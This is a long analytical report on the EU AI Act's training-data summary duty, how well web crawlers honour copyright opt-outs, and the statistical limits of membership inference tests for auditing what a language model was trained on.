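The open projects did best. All nine graded summaries from Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France, Hugging Face, SpeakLeash and Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs got at least a B+ for transparency. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights but got one of the lowest grades, so open weights alone don't predict a good summary. Some commercial developers did fairly well. The German company Aleph Alpha got an A+ for transparency but only a C+ for usefulness, and NVIDIA got a B for one of its model families.

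OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI received similar grades for their summaries. None of the 21 graded summaries scored above a C+ for transparency or a C for usefulness. xAI scored slightly higher than OpenAI for usefulness, even though xAI has challenged a similar California disclosure law in court.

### Which models are missing

The list of 46 models comes from what the lab calls a preliminary analysis, and it probably includes some models that don't need a summary and omits some that do. The lab counts a model as needing one if it is general enough, probably passes the computation threshold, comes from a commercial activity and is on the EU market. It also tries to leave out models that have until 2027, but this can depend on which pre-training run a model is built on, which outsiders seldom know. For example, the list includes Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released on 5 August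 2025, three days after the duty began. If it shares a pre-training run with Claude Opus 4, released that May, its summary is not due until August 2027.

Google has the most models on the list, with 14, partly because it publishes one document for a whole family of models and the lab lists many of those models individually as missing a summary. Some of these entries may reflect a dispute about what a document covers. The list also includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, although the lab found a summary for the related GPT-5.6 Luna. In August, the lab acknowledged that one summary might be enough if Luna were the base model for Sol, but said it planned to treat such models separately in future.

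The list of missing models also leaves out some that may need a summary. In August, the lab found only one Chinese provider with a summary, MiniMax, and criticised the absence of Moonshot, Alibaba, Baidu, Xiaomi, Huawei and others. By December, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek had published summaries, but the list of missing models included no Chinese models. The latest flagships, GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, were in neither list.

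The lab has found no summary from IBM, and four of the company's models are on the missing list. This is surprising because IBM scored high in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. IBM may have published the same information in another form, or the lab may have overlooked a document. Either way, a rightsholder looking for the official summary would have trouble finding it.

These documents are generally hard to find. The lab came across the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident, and found OpenAI's in a general help article about the AI Act instead of with the model's documentation. *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, a mid-2026 post on a personal blog, compares 11 summaries, one of which Maynard had to extract from the source code of a web application. The lab recommends that the AI Office host every summary on a central portal. The portal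 would also show which models lacked a summary, if the AI Office kept its own list of the models that need one.

### Typical defects

The most serious defect the lab reported in August was that no provider had listed the websites it scraped, although the template requires any company that ran a crawler to list the main domains. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 over the alleged scraping of users' comments, but the lab found nothing in Anthropic's summary about which domains the company had scraped. An auditor who can establish that a company ran a crawler can record the missing list as a failure without seeing confidential files. The December table doesn't show whether any company has since added the list.

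Most providers said they had used Common Crawl but didn't specify which version. The archive consists of dated snapshots, and a publisher can search a snapshot for its own pages. Providers don't have to list the archive's domains, so the version may be the only clue a publisher gets. Without it, a newspaper that opted out in 2023 can't tell whether a model used snapshots from before or after it opted out.

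Some companies did not name their crawlers, and the lab gives Mistral as an example. A publisher who doesn't know a crawler's name can't write a rule for it in robots.txt. The publisher could block every unknown crawler, but that might also shut out search engines and archives the publisher wants to admit.

Other defects make it hard to tell how a particular model was trained. Google's summary for the "Gemini Pro family" covers models that the lab believes differ significantly in their training. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models in the same family, and the lab found that these models often differed in important ways, such as the date they went on the market. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, without saying when it collected the rest. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, which gives an auditor no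 definite claim to check about whether it filtered the data for the model in question.

The lab also criticised the summaries for not mentioning any data sources involved in current lawsuits over AI training. This is weaker evidence of a defect, since a company may not have used the disputed source, or the template may not have required the company to name it. The lab made a more specific remark about xAI, whose summary for Grok did not mention any measures against child sexual abuse material in the section on removing illegal content.

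### What the tick boxes reveal

Maynard recorded the simpler answers from seven providers, such as size bands and yes-or-no responses about sources. The answers about user data were the most informative. OpenAI and Meta said they had trained on it, and OpenAI said its data came from products such as ChatGPT and Codex. The developers of Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3 said they had not trained on user data.

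The size bands gave readers very little information. The providers of Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3, a model with only 3 billion parameters, both reported more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest band. The checkboxes show whether a provider used a type of source, but not how much data came from it. A company that took nearly all its data from licensed archives would tick the same box as one that had licensed a single small collection.

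Maynard found no summaries that used the template from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI, and attributed most missing summaries to the 2027 deadline for older models. By 7 August, the lab had found summaries from all three companies. The companies may have published them after Maynard looked, or Maynard may have missed them, which is easy to do without an official register.

### How reliable the grades are

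The paper describes each overall score as the average of the section scores, but its figures don't fit this description. Apertus's section scores for usefulness average 94.49 per cent, but the paper gives an overall score of 97.14 per cent. AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, a page on the project's website, describes a calculation that does fit, in which assessors divide the total points a summary earned by the total it could have earned. Apertus earned 136 out of 140 points for usefulness, which is 97.14 per cent.

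The choice of formula affects the results, because a simple average counts every section equally, while the actual method gives more weight to sections with many important questions. SmolLM3 got zero for the usefulness of its section on synthetic data, but that section carries few points, so the overall score was still 86.01 per cent. A simple average would lower that score to 69.8 per cent and change seven of the ten grades from January. Apertus would still come first and Phi-4 last on both measures, so the main finding doesn't depend on the formula.

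The assessors also counted optional fields as if they were required, to reward providers who disclosed more than the minimum. This lowers the scores of companies that met only their legal duty, but the published weights suggest that the effect is modest. If every question applied, a summary could earn 1,510 points for transparency, including 135 from optional fields, and 383 for usefulness, including 24 from optional fields. A perfect summary with every optional field left blank would therefore score about 91 per cent for transparency and 94 per cent for usefulness, an A for both, so the optional fields can't explain why the leading developers got Cs and Ds.

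A bigger problem is that the grades can hide a missing list of scraped domains, the omission that matters most to rightsholders. The list is worth 50 points for transparency and 50 for usefulness, so an otherwise perfect summary without it would score about 97 per cent (A+) for transparency and 87 per cent (B+) for usefulness. Bielik's section scores imply that it earned none of the 100 points for the list, yet it still got a B+ for transparency. Maynard recorded that Bielik's developers ran no crawler, in which case no list was due and the deduction was a mistake. An auditor should check each required field and use the overall grade only to decide which summaries to examine first.

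The scoring involves judgement. One researcher scored each document, and a second then checked the scores together with the first. They recorded no disagreements, but the second had already seen the first's answers, so this doesn't show that two people would reach the same scores independently. The same researchers wrote the questions, chose the weights, and compared the results with their own impressions. They acknowledge that they have not yet tested the method with providers, rightsholders or the AI Office. Mozilla funded the study and had earlier helped to propose a more demanding template, so the assessors may expect more than the law requires.

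Companies also face different numbers of questions. Bria said it had trained its model only on licensed data, for which the template requires little detail. It got full marks for that section, but a photographer reading the summary would not learn which picture agencies had supplied the images. Bria's high grade means that it completed most of the template well, but a company with a lower grade may have disclosed as much about its data, or more.

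The grades also provide almost no evidence of whether a summary is true. Correctness accounts for about a fifth of the possible transparency points, but the assessors assume that an answer is accurate unless the summary contradicts itself. A false answer can even raise a company's grade. If a company wrongly denied having used a crawler, nearly all the questions about scraped data would no longer count, so it would not lose points for a missing list of domains. The assessors could lower the score if the truth came out later, but they have no access to the records that would reveal it.

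### Whether the summaries help anyone

Open Future worked with Mozilla on a proposed template before the AI Office published its own. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) welcomes the official template's coverage of every stage of training but objects to its broad size bands, its limited disclosure of licensed data and its rule on scraped domains. That rule asks for the top 10 per cent of domains by size of content, "in a representative manner across all modalities where applicable", but doesn't define how to compare text with video. The earlier proposal would have required a separate list for each type of content, such as text, images and video.

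A company could exploit this. An hour of video might take up a gigabyte, as much as 200,000 web pages of 5 kilobytes each, so ranking domains by file size will favor video sites over newspapers, while ranking them by number of items will do the opposite. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* also reported uncertainty about the rule's scope. So far the ambiguity has mattered less than expected, since the lab had found no list of either kind by August. Open Future's other warning, that companies would fill the descriptive fields with vague standard phrases, has proved accurate.

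The European Commission calls the template a "common minimal baseline", and the law firm Slaughter and May notes that parts of the explanatory notice encourage providers to go beyond it. These points support the template as a compromise, but companies worried about lawsuits have little reason to disclose more than the minimum.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, doubt that even a well-completed summary would achieve its purpose. They identify three gaps in laws of this kind. The first is between what a law promises and what it requires companies to disclose. An author who wants to know whether a company used her novel needs what they call membership access, a way to submit a text and learn whether it is in the training data. She can't learn this from a description of the sources, however detailed. Even membership access would require deciding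 what counts as a match, because a dataset may contain extracts, translations or slightly altered copies of the book.

The second gap is in enforcement, which Shen and colleagues illustrate with American food labels. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration tested a random sample of products and found that 48 per cent had inaccurate labels for vitamins A and C. The agency later stopped such sampling. A laboratory can check a food label by testing the product, but an outsider with access only to a finished model can't check most of what a training summary describes. A company that fears lawsuits from rightsholders might also decide that a fine for poor disclosure is the smaller risk.

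The third gap is that publishing a summary may not change what a company does. Consumers can't choose a model with better data practices if all the good models use much the same data. Companies can also over-report. After the United States required food makers to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because over-reporting carried little risk of a penalty. An AI company could similarly list thousands of sources without showing which ones mattered. Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profit organisations, who can interpret them for everyone else. The AI Accountability Lab already does this, but it can only interpret what companies publish.

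In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) objects that even a complete list would show what data a company used but not why. Developers build datasets through many improvised decisions, such as which pages a crawler visits first, and later describe the process as if it had been orderly. Those decisions can favour older, well-connected English-language sites. Orr thinks more detailed lists alone would not make companies accountable for such choices. This is a good argument for researchers who study bias, but it has less force for a photographer who first wants to know whether a company copied her pictures.

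Companies object mainly that disclosure reveals trade secrets. xAI made this argument when it challenged California's law, which requires a high-level summary of training data, and also claimed that the law violates its freedom of speech. According to Orr, a federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026 and xAI is appealing. Open Future (2024) accepts that companies can't share all their training data, but argues that trade secrets should not be a blanket excuse when there are legitimate reasons to publish information about it. In its December 2025 article, Open Future suggested that the large companies have few such secrets, because they all train on nearly everything that is publicly available. If so, their lists of domains would look almost the same, but nobody can test this until at least two of them publish their lists.

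Supporters of disclosure can point out that companies publish less when they don't have to. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) notes that OpenAI described the composition of GPT-3's training data but not GPT-4's. Open Future also argues that summaries could improve public policy even if they didn't help individuals enforce their rights. If the summaries showed that all the leading models depend on the same public material, governments might look for ways to share the profits with the people and institutions that produce it.

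The surveys partly support both sides. Every leading developer that had published nothing in January had produced at least one summary by August, so the duty and the prospect of fines probably changed what companies were willing to publish. But the low usefulness grades reflect the assessors' judgement of what readers could do with the documents. A more direct test would give the summaries to publishers, photographers and privacy organisations and ask them to find out whether a company had used their material, whom to contact, and which crawler to block. AI Accountability Lab's *Recommendations* proposes a similar workshop to improve the template. Its results would also show whether the missing lists and vague answers prevent people from exercising their rights, or whether even a complete summary would fail to answer their questions.

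## Measuring whether crawlers respect copyright opt-outs

Outsiders can check part of duty (c), the copyright policy, without the company's help. A crawler has to request every page from a website's server, which can record each request. The site's owner can then compare these records with the site's opt-out instructions at the time.

### How a crawler reads an opt-out

A crawler starts with a list of web addresses, downloads the pages and adds the links it finds to the list. A well-behaved crawler first requests the site's robots.txt file, which contains groups of rules. Each group names a crawler and the parts of the site it may or may not visit. To keep out GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training data, the owner writes "User-agent: GPTBot" and, on the next line, "Disallow: /", where the slash stands for the whole site. A group headed by an asterisk applies to every crawler the file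 doesn't name. A crawler can ignore the file, so to block one that does, the owner has to refuse its requests at the server or use a network company such as Cloudflare.

OpenAI also runs ChatGPT-User, which fetches a page when a user's question requires it. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*, OpenAI no longer commits to following robots.txt on these visits. An auditor therefore has to ask whether OpenAI later uses the fetched pages as training data.

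Owners can only name crawlers they have heard of, and some published summaries don't name the crawlers used. In a survey of 203 professional artists cited by Hingle (2026), 59 per cent had never heard of robots.txt. Newer signals let owners state a general preference without naming crawlers. The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), from a W3C community group, lets a site reserve its rights in a separate file, in a page's code or in the header the server sends with the page. Cloudflare's Content Signals, introduced in 2025, work inside robots.txt, where the owner can write "Content-Signal: ai-train=no". Photographers can also put a reservation in a picture's IPTC metadata, which is text stored inside the image file.

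On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic proposed another signal. The owner writes ordinary robots.txt rules under an invented crawler name, `__usage_ai-training`, and every participating company treats them as the site's preference on training. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun to support it, OpenAI plans to within months and Google in 2027. Microsoft backs it too, but Meta has made no commitment. *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) notes that no existing rule counts, not even an asterisk group addressed to all crawlers, so owners who have already opted out have to do so again. The signal's scope also varies by company, and *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) says that at Google it will also cover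 material that Gemini looks up to answer questions.

An opt-out works only if the crawler finds it before copying the page. If a newspaper opts out in 2024, articles that crawlers copied in 2022 stay in AI companies' collections. The 2019 copyright directive doesn't specify whether a company can keep training on those copies. The company may argue that it can, because the directive lets it keep lawfully made copies for as long as text and data mining requires. The newspaper could reply that each training run copies the articles again, after it has opted out.

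An opt-out on one site doesn't cover copies elsewhere. If a reader pastes an article into a forum that allows all crawlers, a crawler can obey the forum's robots.txt and still collect the article.

### How many sites opt out

Opt-outs from AI training were rare until 2023. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Longpre and colleagues, examined the robots.txt files of websites in three widely used training collections. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new licensing protocol, reports from that study that the share of the collections' tokens restricted for AI crawlers grew from almost nothing to more than 5 per cent between April 2023 and April 2024. For the most actively maintained sites, the share was more than a quarter.

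Ordinary websites opt out much less often. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million sites in the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains in October 2026. The share with an opt-out ranged from 0.70 per cent in the German domain to 3.82 per cent in the Czech one. By contrast, 41.3 per cent of sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey by IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body.

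Many site owners did not set the opt-out themselves. In the Czech domain, 78 per cent of opt-outs came from the default settings of a web-shop platform or hosting company. The copyright directive requires the rightsholder to reserve the rights, so an AI company could argue that a platform's default isn't a valid opt-out. But a crawler cannot distinguish an owner who never noticed the setting from one who saw it and agreed, so a policy of ignoring defaults would also override the owners who agreed.

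The form of the opt-out may matter more to an auditor. Content Signals were the main form in 81 per cent of Czech opt-outs. Sasson points out that Google's robots.txt software discards lines it doesn't recognise. The robots.txt standard has no Content-Signal line, so a company could follow the standard fully and still miss most Czech opt-outs.

Among sites that opted out by naming specific crawlers, between 20 per cent (Poland) and 42 per cent (Slovakia) named only one company's crawlers. A site that blocks only GPTBot has clearly refused OpenAI, but a competitor can argue that the refusal doesn't apply to its own crawlers.

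### Testing crawlers with changing instructions

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether crawlers obey robots.txt by changing the file on a busy university website (*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*). They started with an almost open site and introduced a stricter version of the file every two weeks. The first asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, the second restricted most of them to one section, and the third closed the whole site to them. Eight crawlers, including Google's Googlebot, kept their access throughout.

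The table gives the scores of seven crawlers on three tests. For the delay test, the score is the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the other two, it is the share of requests that went to permitted pages. A crawler may always fetch robots.txt, which was the only permitted page on the closed site.

| Crawler | Operator | Promised to obey robots.txt | 30-second delay | One section open | Whole site closed |
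|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 40% | 0% | 3% |

GPTBot and ClaudeBot, which collect training data, took no pages once the site was closed. Bytespider, which also collects training data, took closed pages, but ByteDance had not promised that it would obey. Kim and colleagues cite a smaller experiment with the same pattern, in which six of seven AI crawlers obeyed, as their operators had promised. The exception was again Bytespider, whose operator had made no promise. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's and Anthropic's declared training crawlers respected a complete ban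 in early 2025. GPTBot's 31 per cent in the middle test suggests that partial bans were less reliable.

Kim and colleagues conclude that crawlers are less likely to obey stricter instructions. Average compliance scores fell from 62 per cent for the delay to 31 for the single section and 26 for the closed site. Part of this fall comes from how they measured compliance. The delay score was raised by crawlers that already waited 30 seconds between pages before being asked, and by visitors that made only one request, which counted as fully compliant. On the closed site, the score also depends on how often a crawler checks robots.txt. A crawler that takes ten forbidden pages scores 90 per cent if it checks the file 90 times, but 9 per cent if it checks once, so an auditor should count the forbidden pages instead.

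Applebot may have scored low because it followed Apple's published policy. Apple's documentation says that if a robots.txt file names Googlebot but not Applebot, Applebot follows the rules for Googlebot, and the test file let Googlebot in. If so, an auditor would have to decide whether that policy is acceptable, since the site owner had closed the site to every crawler not on the list.

Crawlers can also miss a new opt-out or detect it late. On the closed site, 15 of 47 crawlers never requested robots.txt. In a separate analysis of three sites, fewer than 40 per cent of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked robots.txt at least once a week. Google's guideline is to check it every 24 hours.

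More recently, the analytics firm ScalePost counted about 1 billion requests in 30 days from the crawlers of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to more than 50 publishers' sites, and only 0.15 per cent were for robots.txt, according to Abu-Fadel. That is still about 1.5 million requests, or an average of up to a thousand per site per day. Some crawlers may have made nearly all of these requests, but the low percentage alone doesn't show that any crawler disobeyed robots.txt.

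### Checking who sent a request

Crawlers identify themselves by a name in each request, and anyone can copy that name. Kim and colleagues looked for impostors by comparing the names with the networks the requests came from. If at least 90 per cent of a crawler's requests came from one network, they treated its other requests as suspicious. They flagged 18 crawlers, most with only a few suspicious requests. Googlebot had 33 out of 9,103.

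This rule can mistake genuine requests for fakes. Most requests from AhrefsBot, the crawler of the search-marketing firm Ahrefs, came from a hosting company, so the rule flagged the requests from Ahrefs's own network as possible fakes. An official list of the crawler's addresses is more reliable. OpenAI's published list for GPTBot contained 21 address ranges in August 2026, according to PPC Land. An auditor needs the list as it stood on the day of the request, because companies change their addresses.

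A crawler that hides its name is harder to identify. In a post on 4 August 2025, cited in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of using "stealth, undeclared crawlers". Cloudflare had registered new domains, closed them to all crawlers and asked Perplexity's service about them. The answers contained details from the closed pages. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's browser traffic for Perplexity's, and that an assistant fetching a page for a user is not a crawler. Reddit made a different accusation in its 2025 lawsuit against Anthropic, alleging that Anthropic's crawlers had visited its site more than 100,000 times after the company said it had blocked them. Anthropic disputes Reddit's claims. In both cases, the accused company's records of outgoing requests would be the best evidence.

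Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, traced hidden crawlers by setting up 20 websites that gave every visitor slightly different facts. One crawler might read that Alice came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. If a chatbot then said Los Angeles, its information had probably come through the second crawler. Of the 18 chatbots tested, several used crawlers their companies had not disclosed, and many used crawlers disguised as ordinary browsers. Some chatbots repeated facts that only a search engine's crawler had received. Closing a site did little to prevent this once a search engine had indexed it.

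This is strong evidence about how chatbots look things up, but it doesn't show that anyone trained a model on the pages. Cloudflare's test has the same limitation. To adapt the method to training, researchers would have to wait for a new model and hope that it had memorised a fact from a single obscure page.

### What server logs cannot show

A website's logs don't show when a company gets the site's pages from someone else. Abu-Fadel quotes Paul Bannister of Raptive, which represents publishers, pointing out that the four supporters of the new signal have not promised to stop buying from third-party scrapers or using Common Crawl. In Lawenda's data, only 18 per cent (Hungary) to 53 per cent (Poland) of the sites that blocked AI crawlers by name also blocked Common Crawl's. The rest may have blocked OpenAI's crawler, but OpenAI or its competitors could still download the same pages from Common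 Crawl's archive. Lawsuits have also revealed pirated books in some companies' collections, and the rightsholder's logs don't record those copies because they come from other servers.

If a company trained on archived crawls, an auditor can compare the date of an opt-out with the dates of Common Crawl's snapshots. Common Crawl also keeps the robots.txt files it fetched. Suppose a newspaper blocked Common Crawl's crawler on 1 March 2024 and a company trained on snapshots from 2020 to 2025. Snapshots collected after that date shouldn't contain pages from the newspaper's site, but the earlier ones probably do. The auditor can confirm this by searching the snapshots if the company says which ones it used.

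A recorded visit from a genuine training crawler shows that the company received the page, but it does not show that a particular model was trained on it, because developers discard much of what they collect. This may not matter for the copyright question, since the company had already made a copy.

### What counts as a machine-readable opt-out

Under the copyright directive, rightsholders must reserve their rights "in an appropriate manner", such as machine-readable means for content online. German courts have considered this requirement in a case between the photographer Robert Kneschke and LAION, a non-profit that compiled nearly 6 billion links to images with descriptions. In 2021, LAION downloaded one of Kneschke's pictures from an agency's website to check its description. The agency's terms of use prohibited automated downloading, but only in ordinary English.

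The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024 because LAION could rely on a separate exception for scientific research, which rightsholders cannot opt out of. The court suggested in passing that ordinary language might be machine-readable if software could understand it. In December 2025, the Hamburg Higher Regional Court also ruled for LAION. It held that the general mining exception applied too, because the terms had not been machine-readable with the technology of 2021.

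The second ruling doesn't settle what a crawler must do in 2026, when language models can interpret terms of use at scale. Companies could object to the cost of reading the terms on every site. Few sites are affected, since Lawenda estimates that at most 0.092 per cent of sites in any of the five domains have an opt-out on their terms pages.

The European Commission hoped to reduce this uncertainty with its list of accepted protocols. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes a fragmented field of competing standards. The Commission opened its consultation on 1 December 2025 (Inside Privacy, *European Commission launches consultations on the EU AI Act's copyright provisions*) and held a workshop on 2 June 2026 (CEPIC, *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop*, 2026). Participants disagreed about the seven protocols under discussion, and the Commission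 delayed a second workshop, according to *Copyright & AI*, an article from the Disruptive Competition Project, a technology industry blog.

The technology industry wants to keep robots.txt and improve it through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the standard. The Disruptive Competition Project objects that TDMRep can contradict robots.txt, for example when a site reserves all its rights in TDMRep but allows GPTBot in robots.txt. It adds that websites routinely strip metadata from pictures and that anyone can alter it. CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, replies that metadata has carried rights information with images for more than 20 years. The industry is right that metadata is unreliable proof of ownership, but its frequent removal doesn't justify ignoring it where it remains, and it is one of the few signals that can follow a picture to another site.

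The Code of Practice requires protocols outside formal standards to be widely used by rightsholders. TDMRep would have trouble meeting that requirement on the general web, where it was the main form of no more than 1.73 per cent of opt-outs in any of the five domains. But rightsholders have little reason to adopt a signal that AI companies ignore, so its low use is partly a result of the companies' choices.

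The new training signal isn't an official standard either. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) explains that anyone can submit such a draft to the IETF, and that the IETF's working group had not yet considered this one. The Code commits signatories to later versions of robots.txt only once the IETF has shown that they are workable. However, an auditor can still hold a company to any promise it makes to honour the signal.

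On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament called for a European register of every copyrighted work used in AI training and whether its creator had opted out, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament urges new rules to protect creative works from AI training* (2026). The European Commission said in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) that it was finishing a study of a narrower register, which would hold only opt-outs. This register would use digital fingerprints, codes computed from the works themselves, so a company could recognise a picture wherever it found a copy. The Commission also noted that a case on the mining exception, C-250/25, was pending before the EU's Court of Justice.

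The European Commission consulted on possible changes to copyright law from 29 September to 3 November 2026. Its *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis* lists the use of protected content in AI as one of four topics. The consultation changed no rules, so auditors still have to apply the 2019 copyright directive.

### Training outside the EU

Copyright law applies country by country. If a company collects its data and trains its model entirely in the United States, it may never make a copy that EU copyright law governs. Under Recital 106 of the AI Act, every provider on the EU market should nevertheless meet the copyright duty wherever it trained its model, so that none gains an advantage from lower standards abroad. *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025), by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, calls this reach "very contentious".

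The duty to have a policy is more convincingly read as covering copying outside the EU, because Article 53 regulates the sale of models in the EU, and the EU often sets conditions for products made elsewhere. This reading wouldn't make the American copying an infringement of EU copyright. A provider can still argue that a recital only helps to interpret the law and cannot extend EU copyright to another continent. An auditor should test the company's crawlers wherever they run and record where it made the copies, so that the findings remain useful whichever reading the courts adopt.

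### An audit of a copyright policy

An auditor with access to the company could proceed as follows.

1. **Read the policy.** List the crawlers, contractors, purchased data and downloaded archives it covers, and compare them with the public summary and suppliers' invoices. Note which opt-out signals the company follows and since when.
2. **Test the crawlers.** Set up sites that the company cannot recognise as tests, each with a different signal: a ban by name, an asterisk ban, a Content Signal, TDMRep and picture metadata. Leave one site open to confirm that the crawler visits at all. Then close it and measure how long the crawler takes to stop.
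3. **Check real sites.** Draw a random sample of sites that have opted out and look for them in the company's crawler logs after the date of the opt-out. If the crawler ignores 1 per cent of opt-outs, a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one failure. The sample shouldn't come from Common Crawl, because Lawenda found that lists based on it missed about a third of Slovak opt-outs.
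4. **Follow the failures.** Find out whether the pages entered a training collection, and whether the cause was a single error or a rule in the crawler's software.
5. **Test the complaints procedure.** Read a sample of past complaints and ask a rightsholder with a genuine case to submit a new one. Record how long the company takes to reply, whether it investigates, and whether it corrects the crawler as well as the one page in the complaint.

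## Testing from outside what a model was trained on

Server logs can't show what a company trained its model on, so an auditor without the training data has to look for traces of it in the finished model. Some methods measure how well the model predicts a text, while others check whether it can reproduce the text. The results matter most for duties (c) and (d), because the model's behaviour may contradict what the company says about its sources.

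### How a membership test works

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. Researchers call a text from the training data a member. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) posed the basic problem of deciding, by querying a model, whether a given record was in its training set. One of the paper's datasets held hospital discharge records, where a person's presence in the data is itself private. Researchers call these tests "attacks" because they can expose such private information.

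Most tests on language models start from the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens,

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n,

where p₁ is the probability the model gives the first token, p₂ that of the second, and so on. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the loss is 1.39. Training on the passage raises these probabilities. If each rises by a fifth, to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15, the loss falls to 1.20.

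The simplest test sets a threshold, say 1.3, and counts every text with a lower loss as a member. But some texts are easier to predict than others, so a standard rental contract may fall below the threshold even if the model never saw it, while a poem from the training data may stay above it. More refined tests try to correct for this. Some subtract the loss that a second model, called a reference model, gives the same text. Others divide the loss by the text's compressed size, compare the text with slightly altered versions, or look only at its least probable tokens.

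The true positive rate is the share of members that a test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both. Researchers often summarise a test's performance across all thresholds in one number, the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the test ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. An auditor who plans to accuse a company needs a test that catches a useful share of members while raising very few false alarms, which a good AUC does not guarantee.

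Even a low false alarm rate can mislead. Suppose an auditor runs a test on 1,000 texts, and the test correctly flags 20 per cent of those the model was trained on and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

| | 5% of the texts are members | 50% of the texts are members |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 50 | 500 |
| Members flagged | 10 | 100 |
| Non-members flagged | 9.5 | 5 |
| Chance that a flagged text is a member | 51% | 95% |

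Both columns show the same test, but in the first, nearly half of the items it flags as training data were not used in training. The auditor usually doesn't know which column applies, because the company doesn't disclose what share of the tested items it trained on.

### Why the early successes did not hold up

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five tests on open models with up to 12 billion parameters. These models were trained on the Pile, a public collection with a separate test set, so the researchers knew which texts had been used in training. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except computer code. On the largest model, the best test had an AUC of 0.56 across the whole collection.

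Duan and colleagues suggest two reasons why it is hard to tell whether a model was trained on a particular text. Developers train large models on an enormous amount of text and usually show them each text only about once, so a single text has little effect on the model. Texts outside the training data also overlap with texts in it. In the average Wikipedia article from the test set, 32.5 per cent of the seven-word sequences also appeared somewhere in the training data. When Duan and colleagues replaced even one random token in a text the model had been trained on, the tests almost always classed the text as one it had not been trained on. This could matter in an audit, because a company may have trained on a copy of an article with a different headline or a missing line.

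Other researchers had reported much higher AUCs, above 0.7, but they had generally taken members from before a model's training cutoff and non-members from after it. When Duan and colleagues compared Wikipedia articles from before March 2020 with articles from August 2023 onwards, the AUC of their best test on the largest model rose from 0.58 to 0.80 because the test was picking up differences between old and new articles.

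Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, found this problem in eight published datasets. They separated members from non-members without using a model, and did better than the best reported membership tests on every dataset. On a set of Wikipedia passages, a program that only counted words found 94.7 per cent of the members at a 5 per cent false alarm rate, while the best published test, which did query a model, had found 43.2 per cent. On a set of scientific papers, a rule that flagged any paper citing only work from before 2022 found 10.6 per cent of members with no false alarms.

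Careful matching did not always help. In *SoK*, a review of the field, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) revisited a comparison of old books that some of them had made. Both groups of books dated from 1850 to 1910, but word counts still separated them almost perfectly. Project Gutenberg, the free library that supplied the books, had changed the standard text at the beginning and end of its files. When Meeus and colleagues instead used random splits of the Pile, where word counts did not distinguish the groups, neither the older membership tests nor five newer ones did significantly better than guessing.

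Before querying any model, an auditor should check whether word counts or dates alone can tell the two sets of texts apart. If they can, a good score on the membership test is not evidence about the training data.

### The missing control

Three of the same ETH Zurich researchers and a colleague went further in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024). They argue that no ordinary membership test can prove that a company trained a commercial model on a particular text. The accuser has to show that the model would probably have behaved differently without the text, which requires a second model trained in the same way but without it. Outsiders can't train that model because they don't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and they couldn't afford to repeat the training anyway.

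Testing other texts that the model cannot have seen does not solve this. Zhang and colleagues imagine a model with high loss on every unseen text except one, on which the loss is low in half of all possible training runs. A test based on low loss would raise a false alarm on that text half the time, but testing a thousand other unseen texts would give an estimated false alarm rate of zero.

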